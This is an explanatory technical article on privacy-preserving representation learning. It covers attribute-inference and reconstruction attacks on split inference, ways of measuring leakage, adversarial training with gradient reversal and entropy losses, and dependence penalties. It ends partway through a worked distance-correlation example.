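# Privacy-Preserving Representation Learning: Removing Sensitive Information and What It Costs in Accuracy

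## What is a privacy-preserving representation, and whom does it protect against?

Privacy-preserving representation learning aims to let people give data to someone else's model without revealing everything the data contains. A neural network turns a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from that list. Researchers train the step that produces the list so that it still supports the intended answer but reveals little about something the person wants to keep private, such as their age, race or identity. The idea predates today's large models. *Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2016) cites linear filters for face images from 2012 and extends the approach to neural networks. These methods protect the people who use a finished model. Preventing a model from revealing information about the people in its training data is a separate problem.

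### A smile, a face and a server

Suppose a phone app detects whether the phone's owner is smiling. The phone runs the first few layers of a neural network on a photo of the owner's face and sends the resulting numbers to a company's server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. The company should learn whether the person is smiling but not their race.

In this example, X is the photo, Y is the task label (smiling or not), S is the sensitive attribute (race), and Z is the list of numbers that leaves the phone. The encoder is the part of the network on the phone, a function f with Z = f(X). Engineers call this arrangement split inference and also propose it for much larger models. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies it for large language models, where the user's device runs a small initial segment and sends only that segment's output.

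Sending Z instead of X does not by itself keep race private. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise smiling, using a public set of about 13,000 face photos. They did not train it to predict race, but an attacker who had the numbers in its last layer could guess whether a photo was labelled "White" more accurately than one who knew only whether the person smiled.

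Running the whole network on the phone and sending only a yes or a no would fix this, but *Deep Private-Feature Extraction* (Osia, Taheri and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why that is often impossible: the best model may be too demanding for the device, and the provider may not want to hand it over. Neither reason is very strong for detecting smiles, since a small network is enough. Both are strong for language models with billions of parameters, and Fan and Wang list protecting the provider's intellectual property as one benefit of splitting the model.

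Sending only the answer can also reveal a sensitive attribute if the provider trained the model. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, trained smile detectors that output a single probability, where anything above one half means a smile. The training also pushed that probability close to 0 or 1 for people with one value of a second attribute and towards the middle for everyone else, so the provider could read off both. On celebrity photos with sex as the hidden attribute, the detector was 91.7% accurate on smiles, against 92.1% for an ordinary one, but the provider's guesses about sex went from 68.2% right to 94.2%. The ordinary detector revealed hardly anything about sex, because always guessing the more common value would be right for about two thirds of the photos. So an answer leaks mostly when Y and S are correlated or the provider cheats, while Z can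 leak even if everyone trained the model in good faith.

Unlike a photo, a table of customer or patient data may have a column for a sensitive attribute such as race, and most people would first try deleting it. This fails when other columns encode the same information, which Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, call redundant encoding. Their example is a shopper who wants to hide their age but shares a purchase history, which is itself evidence of age. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, measured the effect on medical records of over 55,000 patients, with 112 yes/no features and no age. They trained a network to predict whether a mortality index was above zero, then trained another classifier to predict each patient's age range, out of nine, from the network's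 representation. The classifier was right 32.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common range.

### Hiding an attribute is not the same as hiding the input

Papers use "privacy" for two goals, sometimes both in the same paper. Attribute privacy means that an attacker cannot infer the sensitive attribute S. Protection against reconstruction means that an attacker cannot rebuild the input X, such as a photo or typed prompt. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) tests the two separately, which seems right because achieving one goal is little evidence of achieving the other.

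Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, class attribute inference as partial inversion, in which the attacker recovers one hidden feature instead of the whole record. This is a sensible way to sort attacks, but preventing full reconstruction does not prevent attribute inference. Nobody can reconstruct a face exactly from a badly blurred photo, yet, as Hamm points out, gender or race may still be recognisable. Conversely, an encoder could remove race from Z and still leave enough information to reconstruct the room behind the person or the writing on their shirt. Perfectly hiding S does rule out an exact copy of X, since the copy would reveal S, but a rough copy can still do a lot of harm.

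Reconstruction is a practical threat. Fan and Wang's attack searches for an input whose representation matches the one the server received, then converts the result back into words. For each of ten language models, it recovered an average of more than 90% of the tokens (words or word pieces) in users' prompts.

### The attacker

The adversary is usually whoever runs the server. This operator is typically assumed to be honest but curious, meaning they carry out the agreed computation correctly but then try to learn whatever they can from the data they receive. Anyone else who obtains Z, through a breach or a resale, can mount the same attack.

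In the attack Song and Shmatikov describe, the attacker has a stranger's Z, can run the encoder on inputs of their choosing, and holds examples for which S is known. They run those examples through the encoder, train an ordinary classifier on the resulting pairs of Z and S, and apply it to the stranger's Z to predict S. The attacker doesn't need to break into the phone. Stadler and colleagues use a random forest as the classifier, which takes a vote among decision trees (50 in their case), and give the attacker a fifth of the dataset. Labelled examples of faces are easy to get, since the public UTKFace collection has over 23,000 images marked with age, gender and race.

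Papers differ in how much they let the attacker know:

- Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker has no outside information beyond the processed data.
- In *PrivDFS* (2025) the attacker can query the encoder but cannot read its parameters, and has one of three grades of data: examples that resemble the victim's, examples from the same distribution, or an unlimited supply.
- Fan and Wang give the server every parameter of the encoder.

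The last assumption is reasonable in split inference because the provider normally built the encoder. A defence that relies on keeping the encoder secret from the provider therefore offers little protection.

### What the training minimises

Nearly all the methods have the same overall shape. They choose the encoder that minimises

task loss + λ × leakage

where the task loss measures mistakes about Y, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much hiding S counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. If λ is enormous, the best encoder outputs the same numbers for every photo, which hides race perfectly and is useless. Both Hamm and Zhao and colleagues include the task term to rule out that degenerate solution. In between, accuracy and privacy can conflict, most plainly when Y and S go together in the population.

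The theory usually measures leakage with entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, counted in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log2 p(s)

The sum runs over the possible values of S, and p(s) is the share of people with each value. An attribute that splits people 50/50 has an entropy of 1 bit. One that splits them 80/20 has 0.72 bits, because it is easier to guess, and one that everybody shares has none. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

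I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

or how many bits of uncertainty about S disappear once Z is known. It is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

Zhao and colleagues show that, if the classifiers could be arbitrarily powerful, training against a simulated attacker amounts to choosing the encoder that minimises H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z). The encoder's output Z should leave little doubt about the smile (Y) and a lot of doubt about race (S). Osia and colleagues maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S), with β in the role of λ. The two objectives are equivalent because the data fix H(Y) and H(S), and no encoder can change them.

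Estimating mutual information for a long list of continuous numbers is hard in practice. Hamm gives this as a reason to measure privacy by the errors of the best classifier that tries to predict the sensitive attribute. Methods differ largely in which computable quantity they use in place of the leakage term.

### How to read an attacker's accuracy

Experiments mostly report how often an attacker guesses S correctly, and the bare percentage means very little. Take an attacker who is right 82% of the time. If 80% of people share one value of S, someone who has never seen Z can score 80% by always naming that value. If the attribute is balanced, the same strategy scores 50%. Stadler and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's gain over this baseline guess:

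gain = log2 (accuracy with Z / accuracy of the baseline guess)

The gain is log2(0.82/0.80) = 0.04 bits for the 80/20 attribute and log2(0.82/0.50) = 0.71 bits for the balanced one. A gain of one bit means that Z doubles the chance of a correct guess. The age attack on medical records raised that chance from 16.0% to 32.5%, a gain of slightly more than one bit. The maximum possible gain also depends on the attribute, since a perfect attacker gains 1 bit on a balanced yes/no attribute and only 0.32 bits on the 80/20 one.

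Some published attacks have failed this check. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) re-ran several attacks that fill in a missing attribute of a training record by querying the model. These attacks target the training data rather than Z, but the same comparison applies. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of four settings. The paper also used a stricter baseline, imputation, which guesses the attribute from everything else the attacker already knows about the person. For race in census data, the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation 82% and the best attack 83%, so an attacker could have matched nearly all of the best attack's accuracy without the model.

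However, the gain can be zero even when Z reveals information about the sensitive attribute. In the 80/20 example, suppose that for some people Z raises the probability of the rarer value from 20% to 45%. The best guess is still the common value, so accuracy stays at 80% and the gain is zero. Yet the attacker knows that these people are more than twice as likely as average to have the rarer value. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows more generally that if one value keeps a probability of at least one half whatever the attacker observes, accuracy does not change, even when the observation and the secret are dependent.

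Zhao and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage, which does not depend on how common each value of the sensitive attribute is. For a yes/no attribute S, the advantage is the difference between how often the attacker predicts "yes" for people with S = 1 and for people with S = 0. An attacker who is right about 95% of the majority and 30% of the minority has an overall accuracy of 82% and a gain of 0.04 bits, but an advantage of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the attacker look considerably more harmful.

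Mutual information can mislead too, because it is an average. In an example from Issa and colleagues, worked out here for an 80-bit secret key, one leaky channel reveals the entire key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. Another always reveals only the first 11 bits. The second channel is leakier by mutual information, at 11 bits against about 10.2. But an eavesdropper has at least a one in eight chance of getting the whole key from the first channel, and a one in 2^69 chance from the second. Likewise, the average leakage for Z can be low even if a few people are fully exposed.

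### Differential privacy, encryption and fairness

Differential privacy, the best-known formal definition of privacy, limits how well an observer can tell whether a given person's record was in a dataset. In its original form, it applies to a computation on a database and requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Hamm stresses that it doesn't stop anyone from applying patterns that hold across the population to a new person. Jayaraman and Evans found that differentially private training did not prevent their attribute inference.

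A stricter version, local differential privacy, puts the guarantee on the phone. The encoder now has to add randomness, and for any two inputs x and x′ and any output z it must satisfy

Pr[f(x) = z] ≤ 2^ε × Pr[f(x′) = z]

where a smaller ε means more privacy. (Stadler and colleagues use powers of 2 to match their bits; the convention is powers of e.) This does limit attribute inference, and for every attribute at once. With ε = 1, seeing Z can at most double the odds, so nobody can guess a balanced attribute correctly more than two times in three. The trouble is that smiling is an attribute as well, and the same cap applies to the server's useful answer.

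Methods that hide one chosen attribute try to avoid the cap by hiding some differences between inputs and preserving others. For example, two faces that differ only in race should produce similar representations, while a difference in smile should remain detectable. These methods offer a weaker guarantee. Hamm describes the minimax filter's guarantee as tied to particular tasks and true only on average, and warns that filtered data can become unsafe if people later consider a different attribute sensitive.

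Encryption aims to hide everything by letting a server compute on data that its operator cannot read, so neither race nor smile is visible during the computation. Osia and colleagues judged the overhead too high for complex networks in 2018, and Fan and Wang still consider it impractical for language models on phones and similar devices. Encryption also doesn't help against a rigged model if the provider sees the decrypted answer, since the smile detectors of Malekzadeh and colleagues encode the hidden attribute in that answer.

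Fairness research uses many of the same training techniques for a different purpose. One common fairness requirement, equalised odds, is that a model's false-positive and false-negative rates match across groups. This constrains only the model's decisions, so a lender's model could meet it while its inner layers still encode every applicant's race. That may be acceptable for fairness, but in split inference the phone sends out the output of an inner layer, so privacy depends on how well the most capable attacker could guess S from that output.

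## How does adversarial training remove a sensitive attribute?

Adversarial training measures leakage by how well a classifier, the training adversary, can predict the sensitive attribute S from the representation Z. As the adversary learns to predict S, the encoder learns to produce a Z that supports the task but makes S harder for the adversary to predict. In the smile example, one small network uses the numbers that leave the phone to predict whether the person is smiling, while another uses the same numbers to predict race. The encoder's score improves when the smile predictions get better and when the race predictions get worse.

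### Where the idea came from

Researchers were training one network to make another fail before they applied the method to privacy. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the idea to a 1991 report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted codes whose numbers were independent of one another. The version that most later papers adapt comes from domain adaptation, the problem of getting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) used labelled images of handwritten digits and unlabelled images of digits blended into colour photos. They trained a network to recognise the digits and a domain classifier to tell which collection an image came from, while training the shared layers to make the two collections indistinguishable. Accuracy on the blended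 digits rose from 57% to 81%.

Edwards and Storkey hid a personal attribute instead of the collection. With census data, they hid gender while predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, and with hospital records, they hid whether the patient was white while predicting readmission. They also trained a network to remove text from face photos without showing it the same photo with and without the text. Hamm's minimax filter applied the same idea to people who want to release their own data without letting the recipient infer who they are.

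Privacy requires more thorough removal than domain adaptation does. In domain adaptation, hiding which collection an image came from is only a means to better digit recognition, so a leftover trace does no harm if the digits are recognized correctly. For privacy, removing the sensitive attribute is the goal itself, so a leftover trace is a failure.

### The objective and one training round

Besides the encoder f, the method needs a task head h, which turns Z into a probability for each value of Y, and an adversary a, which does the same for S. The usual loss for both classifiers is cross-entropy: −ln p, averaged over examples, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true value. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing. An even guess between two values costs 0.69 (which is one bit, in natural logarithms), and giving the true value a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. With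 L_Y for the task head's loss and L_S for the adversary's, the objective is

min over f and h, max over a, of L_Y(f, h) − λ L_S(f, a)

Because of the minus sign, maximising over a minimises L_S, which gives the most accurate adversary. Minimising over f then makes that adversary's loss as large as possible while keeping the task loss low. Hamm puts a weight ρ on the task loss instead, so his ρ corresponds to 1/λ.

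One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples with labels for both Y and S, and compute Z for each.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the adversary to lower L_S, in one step or several.
3. Hold the adversary fixed. Adjust the task head to lower L_Y, and the encoder to lower L_Y − λL_S.

After many rounds, the engineers discard the adversary. The phone keeps the encoder and the server keeps the task head.

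Papers differ in how they schedule these steps. Edwards and Storkey alternate one step for the adversary with one step for everything else. Hamm trains both classifiers until they are close to their best before each encoder step. Ganin and Lempitsky update all the networks in a single pass, using a gradient reversal layer.

The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight grows, so training moves each weight the opposite way. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by −λ. The adversary's own weights therefore receive the ordinary gradient, which makes it more accurate, while the encoder's weights receive the reversed one. Each encoder weight w follows the rule

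w ← w − μ (∂L_Y/∂w − λ ∂L_S/∂w)

where μ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of a step. The layer became popular largely because it is so easy to add. It has no weights of its own, and standard training software can handle the rest.

Suppose the task loss has a gradient of 0.30 with respect to one encoder weight, the adversary's loss has a gradient of 0.20, and the learning rate is 0.1. If λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, so the weight falls by 0.02. This lowers both losses, which helps the adversary as well as the task. The penalty has only made the step smaller. If λ = 1.5, the two terms cancel and the weight doesn't change. If λ = 2, the combined gradient is −0.10, so the weight rises by 0.01, which hurts both the adversary and the task.

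A real encoder has thousands or millions of weights, and for some of them the two gradients have opposite signs, so a single change improves the task predictions and worsens the adversary's. While such changes are available, privacy can be increased with little loss of accuracy. A larger λ does not always increase privacy further. In Edwards and Storkey's census experiment, raising the relative weight on the adversary steadily narrowed the gap between how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women, but further increases eventually had little effect.

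### What perfect classifiers would do

The objective becomes much simpler if both classifiers are always the best possible ones for the current encoder. Suppose that 70% of the people who share a certain Z have S = 1. An adversary that gives S = 1 a probability of q for these people has an average loss of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals the entropy of a 70/30 split, 0.61 (or 0.88 bits). The same holds for every other Z, so the average loss of a perfect adversary is the conditional entropy H(S|Z). By the same reasoning a perfect task head's loss is H(Y|Z). Substituting both leaves the encoder as the only thing to choose:

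min over f of H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z)

which is the entropy objective of Zhao and colleagues.

The equivalent form, which maximises I(Y;Z) − λI(S;Z), shows how large λ has to be before the best encoder is one that outputs the same numbers for everyone. Such a constant encoder scores zero, so another encoder beats it only if I(Y;Z) is greater than λI(S;Z). Any encoder that leaks information about S therefore does worse than the constant one once λ is large enough. For example, an encoder that conveys one bit about smiling and leaks a tenth of a bit about race is better than the constant encoder only while λ is below 10.

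If Y and S are the same variable, the objective is (1 − λ)H(S|Z). The best encoder reveals as much as it can about S when λ is below 1 and nothing when λ is above 1, so no value of λ favors revealing only part of S. Hamm makes the same point with ρ.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the optimal encoder leaves H(S|Z) = H* bits of uncertainty about a yes/no attribute S, anyone who sees only Z will guess S wrong at least H*/(2 log2(6/H*)) of the time. For a balanced attribute that Z hides perfectly, H* is 1 and the guaranteed error rate is 19%, while the true rate is 50%, so the bound is loose. The main difficulty in practice is that nobody knows H*. A real adversary's loss is never lower than H(S|Z) and may be far higher, so a high loss can mean either that Z hides S or that the adversary is weak.

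### Hiding who is speaking or walking

Hamm tested the minimax filter on three kinds of personal data. For the speech and motion data, the attribute to hide was the person's identity. Before any filtering, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, predicted both the task label and the hidden attribute well above random guessing:

| Data | Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Random guess |
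|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photos | Smiling or not | Gender | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Speech | Happy or not | Which of 43 speakers | 84% | 62% | 2% |
| Phone motion sensors | Which of six activities | Which of 15 people | 97% | 70% | 7% |

The speech data consisted only of the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of some sound-spectrum measurements over each sentence, with no recordings. Those statistics were enough to identify the correct speaker out of 43 more than half the time.

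Speaker identification accuracy was still about 40–50% after the data were shortened with random projection or principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The minimax filter brought it close to 2%, the accuracy of random guessing, and gave the best emotion recognition accuracy of the filters Hamm compared. It also brought identification from motion data and gender prediction from faces close to chance, with little loss of accuracy on the intended tasks. A two-layer neural network filter hid speakers best, but a linear filter was better at hiding gender and the identity of people in the motion data.

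These results are encouraging but have two weaknesses. The attacker was logistic regression, the same kind of classifier Hamm used as the training adversary, so the test does not show what a more flexible attacker could recover. With only 100 photos in the face test, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 40% or 60%.

The people who use such a filter are usually not in its training data, so Hamm also bounds how much worse a learned filter can do on new data than the ideal one. For linear filters and logistic classifiers, with inputs of length at most 1, the gap in the combined loss is at most 4(1 + ρ)/√N for N training examples. With Hamm's setting of ρ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.44, and halving it takes four times as much data.

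### Adding noise to the filter

The basic minimax filter always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot satisfy differential privacy. Hamm's noisy minimax filter adds randomness on the user's device. The device first limits the output vector's norm, or distance from zero, which limits how far apart any two people's outputs can be. It then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum distance divided by ε.

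The device can add noise before or after filtering. Filtering first often works better. If faces differ more between people than between one person's smiling and neutral expressions, removing the differences between people brings all the outputs closer together, so the device needs less noise for the same ε. Filtering first preserved more task accuracy on the face and motion data, while the two orders were about equal on speech. Adding noise to the raw data first is safer if users don't trust whoever trains the filter, because later processing can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

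Hamm then compared noisy minimax filters with noisy principal components, using 20 numbers per person. Without noise, an attacker who saw the principal components correctly identified gender 80% of the time, the speaker 50% and the person in the motion data 30%. Adding noise to the principal components stopped these attacks only when ε was 10 or less, but that much noise also ruined the data for the task. With the minimax filter, the attacker stayed near chance at every noise level, even without noise.

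The filter stops the attribute inference, and the noise provides the formal guarantee. That guarantee is very weak at these noise levels. Hamm's definition uses powers of e, so at ε = 10 one person's data can make an output e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as another person's would. This combination therefore does not provide both a meaningful ε and a useful representation.

### The inversion trap

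A more basic flaw in maximising the adversary's loss is that the loss can be high even when the representation still reveals S. Suppose S is a balanced yes/no attribute, and the encoder changes until the adversary gives the true value a probability of 0.1 for every person. The adversary's loss is then −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, much higher than the 0.69 it would get under perfect privacy, where it could do no better than answer 50/50 for everyone. But the adversary is now wrong about every person, so anybody who reverses its answers learns S for all of them.

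Zhao and colleagues prove that their measure of an adversary's advantage reaches its maximum of 1 both when the adversary is always right and when it is always wrong. An encoder that makes the adversary always wrong therefore still reveals the sensitive attribute, because anyone can recover it by reversing the adversary's answers. This would not happen with the best adversary for that encoder, which would already have reversed its answers. It happens in practice because the encoder is trained against the current adversary, and the loss does not stop it from pushing the adversary's accuracy below chance.

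In *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) write that the adversary then tends to flip the sign of its predictions, the encoder moves the other way, and training oscillates. *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) likewise lists features with flipped predictions among the trivial solutions that gradient reversal can produce. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023), which applies adversarial training to data about people and the links between them, replaces the plain cross-entropy loss partly to keep flipped attributes from leaking.

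### Maximum entropy

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, avoid the trap by giving the encoder a different goal. The adversary still learns to predict S as well as it can. The encoder, however, no longer maximises the adversary's loss. It maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction, or equivalently minimises

KL(q ‖ U) = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/U(s))

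Here q(s) is the probability the adversary assigns to each value of S, and U assigns every value the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal.

In the inversion example, the adversary predicts 0.1 for the true value and 0.9 for the false one. The entropy of this prediction is 0.33, the same as if the adversary had given the true value 0.9. This is well below the maximum of 0.69, so the encoder pushes the prediction back towards 50/50 in both cases. Tzeng and colleagues describe an earlier loss for domain adaptation that works in much the same way, by comparing the adversary's prediction with an even split.

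The difference also appears with more than two values. Roy and Boddeti give an example in which the true value is the first of three. One adversary outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another outputs 0.33 for each. Both have the same loss because they give the true value the same probability, but only the uneven prediction contains information. An encoder that only lowers the probability of the true value can leave the adversary increasingly confident about the others.

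Another advantage is that the encoder's entropy term does not use the true value of S. The adversary needs examples labeled with S, but the encoder can also train on data from people who never disclosed it.

The best encoder leaves the adversary with a uniform prediction, as Roy and Boddeti claim, only if all values of the sensitive attribute are equally common. If 80% of people share one value, a good adversary that learns nothing from Z predicts 80/20, not 50/50. This does no harm with a perfect adversary, because its average entropy can't exceed that of an 80/20 split, and the encoder reaches that maximum only when Z reveals nothing about the attribute. With an imperfect adversary, the loss keeps pushing the prediction away from 80/20 and toward 50/50. Comparing the prediction with the population shares instead of U would remove this problem.

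Roy and Boddeti fixed the encoder and then trained a new adversary to test it. On photos of 38 people lit from five directions, the task was to recognise the person and hide the lighting direction. The new adversary identified the lighting 57% of the time with the older loss and 40% of the time with the maximum-entropy loss. Accuracy on identity was 89% for both. The maximum-entropy loss therefore hid the lighting better, but 40% is still twice the accuracy of random guessing among five directions.

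### Focal entropy

A uniform target treats all wrong answers alike. If S is a person's identity, an encoder can make progress by confusing the adversary about people who look nothing alike, while two similar faces remain easy to tell apart. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, therefore concentrate the confusion on similar people. For each input they divide the N possible values of S into N_s similar ones and N_d dissimilar ones, using known labels or the similarity scores of a model. They then replace U with a target τ:

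τ(s) = N_d / (N_s² + N_d N_s) for each similar value

τ(s) = N_s / (N_d² + N_s N_d) for each dissimilar value

The encoder minimises KL(q ‖ τ). With 100 values, of which 5 are similar, the target τ gives each similar value 19% and each of the others about 0.05%, so the similar group gets 95% of the total. In their own description, however, Klein and Nabi write that the two groups share the probability equally, which would mean 10% for each similar value and about 0.5% for each of the others.

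Under either reading, the target τ reveals some information about the sensitive attribute. An attacker who knows nothing about which of 100 equally common values is correct faces 6.6 bits of uncertainty. An adversary whose prediction matches τ faces only 2.8 bits under the formula, or 5.4 with an equal split. Focal entropy hides which member of a similar group someone is, but it reveals a good deal about the group.

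Sometimes the task requires the representation to reveal a group of similar classes. One of Klein and Nabi's tests uses small images in 100 classes, such as oaks and maples, grouped into 20 categories of five classes each. The task is to predict the category while hiding the class. Any representation that reveals the category narrows the class down to five, so a uniform target over all 100 classes conflicts with the task. A target that puts 19% on each of five similar classes hardly conflicts with it. Revealing the group is harder to justify when the aim is to hide the identity of a face, for which they use 16 similar people.

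Klein and Nabi train with a simpler loss that pushes the adversary's prediction towards uniformity within each group separately. For the other datasets, including the lit faces and two with gender as the hidden attribute, they set the number of similar values equal to the total, which reduces the loss to ordinary maximum entropy. Any gain over Roy and Boddeti on these datasets must therefore come from something other than the loss. One possible source is the encoder's design, which splits the representation into a part for the task and a residual part that absorbs S, then discards the residual after training.

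The comparison is also uncertain because the two papers report different results for the maximum-entropy method. Klein and Nabi list 57% on the lighting attack, where Roy and Boddeti reported 40%. On a German credit dataset, Klein and Nabi list 72% task accuracy and 80% for the attacker, where Roy and Boddeti reported 86% and 73%. The wider set of experiments on standard datasets is therefore a better basis for judging how much accuracy focal entropy preserves.

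### Why training is unstable, and what helps

Edwards and Storkey acknowledge that adversarial models are hard to train. One reason is that the quality of each encoder update depends on the adversary. Hamm's algorithm relies on a 1967 theorem by Danskin. By that theorem, if the current encoder has a single best adversary, the gradient computed against that adversary is the true gradient of the whole objective. If the adversary has not yet caught up with the current encoder, the encoder follows the gradient of a different function and may remove only the information that this adversary used.

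The obvious remedy is to take more adversary steps for each encoder step, and experiments on standard datasets have measured how much this helps. Hamm goes furthest, training the adversary almost to its optimum before each encoder step. This is quick for logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and Hamm calls his procedure a heuristic in that case.

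A very accurate adversary also causes problems. For a yes/no attribute, if the adversary gives the true value a probability of p, the reversed gradient at the adversary's output has size 1 − p before multiplying by λ. It is 0.001 when p is 0.999, 0.5 at chance, and 0.9 when p is 0.1. The gradient therefore pushes the encoder least when Z exposes S most clearly, and most when the encoder is already in the inversion trap.

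Tzeng and colleagues note that the adversary often becomes accurate early in training, which leaves the encoder with almost no gradient. A common fix is to train the encoder on swapped labels, which raises the gradient to almost 1 when the adversary assigns probability p = 0.999 to the true value of S. But this loss is lowest when the adversary is always wrong, and the representation then still reveals S. Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from this fix. Training the encoder to maximize the entropy of the adversary's prediction avoids rewarding wrong answers, but the gradient at p = 0.999 is still only about 0.007.

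Several remedies keep the adversary and the encoder roughly in balance:

- Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ gradually, because an untrained adversary sends back mostly noise. Their λ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.
- Klein and Nabi train without the adversary at first and add it once the encoder produces useful representations.
- Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above, say, 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy was below, say, 60%. They report that this sometimes helped.
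- Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, train recommendation models on users' own devices and reverse the gradient only when the adversary guesses a user's attribute correctly.

Li and colleagues' rule also helps prevent the inversion trap, since the push stops as soon as the adversary gets a person's attribute wrong. In their setting, training can leak S, because the adversary learns from each user's true attribute and the gradients that a device sends to the server can reveal it. Li and colleagues add randomness to the adversary to prevent this.

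Individual examples can also destabilize adversarial training. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, cites earlier work in which an unusual data point produced a very large gradient from the adversary and capping the gradient's size helped.

Even with well-behaved data and a good schedule, the shape of the objective makes convergence hard to guarantee. The standard convergence proofs for such games require the objective to be convex in the encoder's parameters and concave in the adversary's. Hamm shows that the privacy term is concave in both, even when the encoder and the adversary are linear.

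Roy and Boddeti give a small example with one weight each for the encoder, adversary and task head. With the task head's weight fixed at zero, the usual game circled the solution without reaching it, while the maximum-entropy game converged. The example is artificial because its single input contains no information about S, and both games converged with a slightly different adversary. Still, it shows that cycling can occur without noisy data or large networks.

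The last problem is capacity, the range of patterns an adversary can detect. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and S is "yes" when they match. The best logistic regression outputs 50/50 for everyone, so Z would appear perfectly private if the adversary were a logistic regression. But an attacker could recover S every time by multiplying the two numbers. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account of the gradient reversal method, addresses capacity by requiring that the adversary be able to represent every function the task head can. That is enough for domain adaptation, where only the task head will use Z, but an attacker trying to recover S can choose a much larger classifier.

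*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover information that a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. Hamm's objective can easily accommodate this because it already allows a weighted sum of adversaries, which he uses to hide several attributes at once. Adding adversaries blocks more ways of recovering S, but an attacker who trains a new classifier after the encoder is fixed may still find another.

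## How do penalties on statistical dependence work?

A dependence penalty replaces the training adversary with a formula. For each batch of examples, the software computes a number that measures how strongly the representations Z depend on the sensitive attribute S, and adds λ times that number to the task loss. The encoder then minimises the sum as usual. Without a second network, training can't fail because an adversary lags behind the encoder or because the two networks cycle without converging. The penalty also avoids the inversion trap, because a good formula measures the dependence itself rather than how often a classifier is wrong.

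The penalty formula is hard to choose. It must be differentiable and fast enough to compute on every batch, and it should be zero only when Z reveals nothing about S.

### Covariance and its blind spot

The simplest candidate is the covariance,

cov(Z, S) = E[ZS] − E[Z]E[S]

where E is the average over the population. It is positive if Z tends to be high when S is high, and negative if Z tends to be low. When Z is a list of numbers, the penalty can add up the squared covariance of each number with S.

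Covariance only detects linear relations. Suppose S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z = S². Both S and ZS = S³ average to zero, so the covariance is zero even though S determines Z. An attacker who sees Z = 0 knows that S is 0, and one who sees Z = 1 knows that S is −1 or 1. Seeing Z therefore doubles the attacker's chance of guessing S correctly, from a baseline of one third to two thirds, which is a gain of one bit.

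For a yes/no attribute S, zero covariance means only that both groups have the same average Z. If Z is 0 for everyone in one group and either −1 or 1, equally often, in the other, the averages match but Z reveals S exactly. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out that zero covariance guarantees independence only for Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. A covariance penalty stops an attacker who uses linear regression, but an attacker can use a nonlinear method instead.

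### Distance correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proposed a measure that compares distances instead of values. If Z depends on S, the distance between two people in S carries some information about their distance in Z. For the example above, take three people with S = −1, 0, 1 and Z = 1, 0, 1. The calculation has four steps:

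1. Compute the distance between every pair of people, once for S and once for Z. The rows of the S table are (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). Those of the Z table are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).
2. Double-centre both tables: from each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Measured in ninths, the S table becomes (−10, 2, 8), (2, −4, 2), (8, 2, −10), and the Z table becomes (−2, 4, −2), (4, −8, 4), (−2, 4, −2).
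3. Multiply the two centred tables entry by entry and average the nine products. The result is 8/81, or 0.099, the squared distance covariance.
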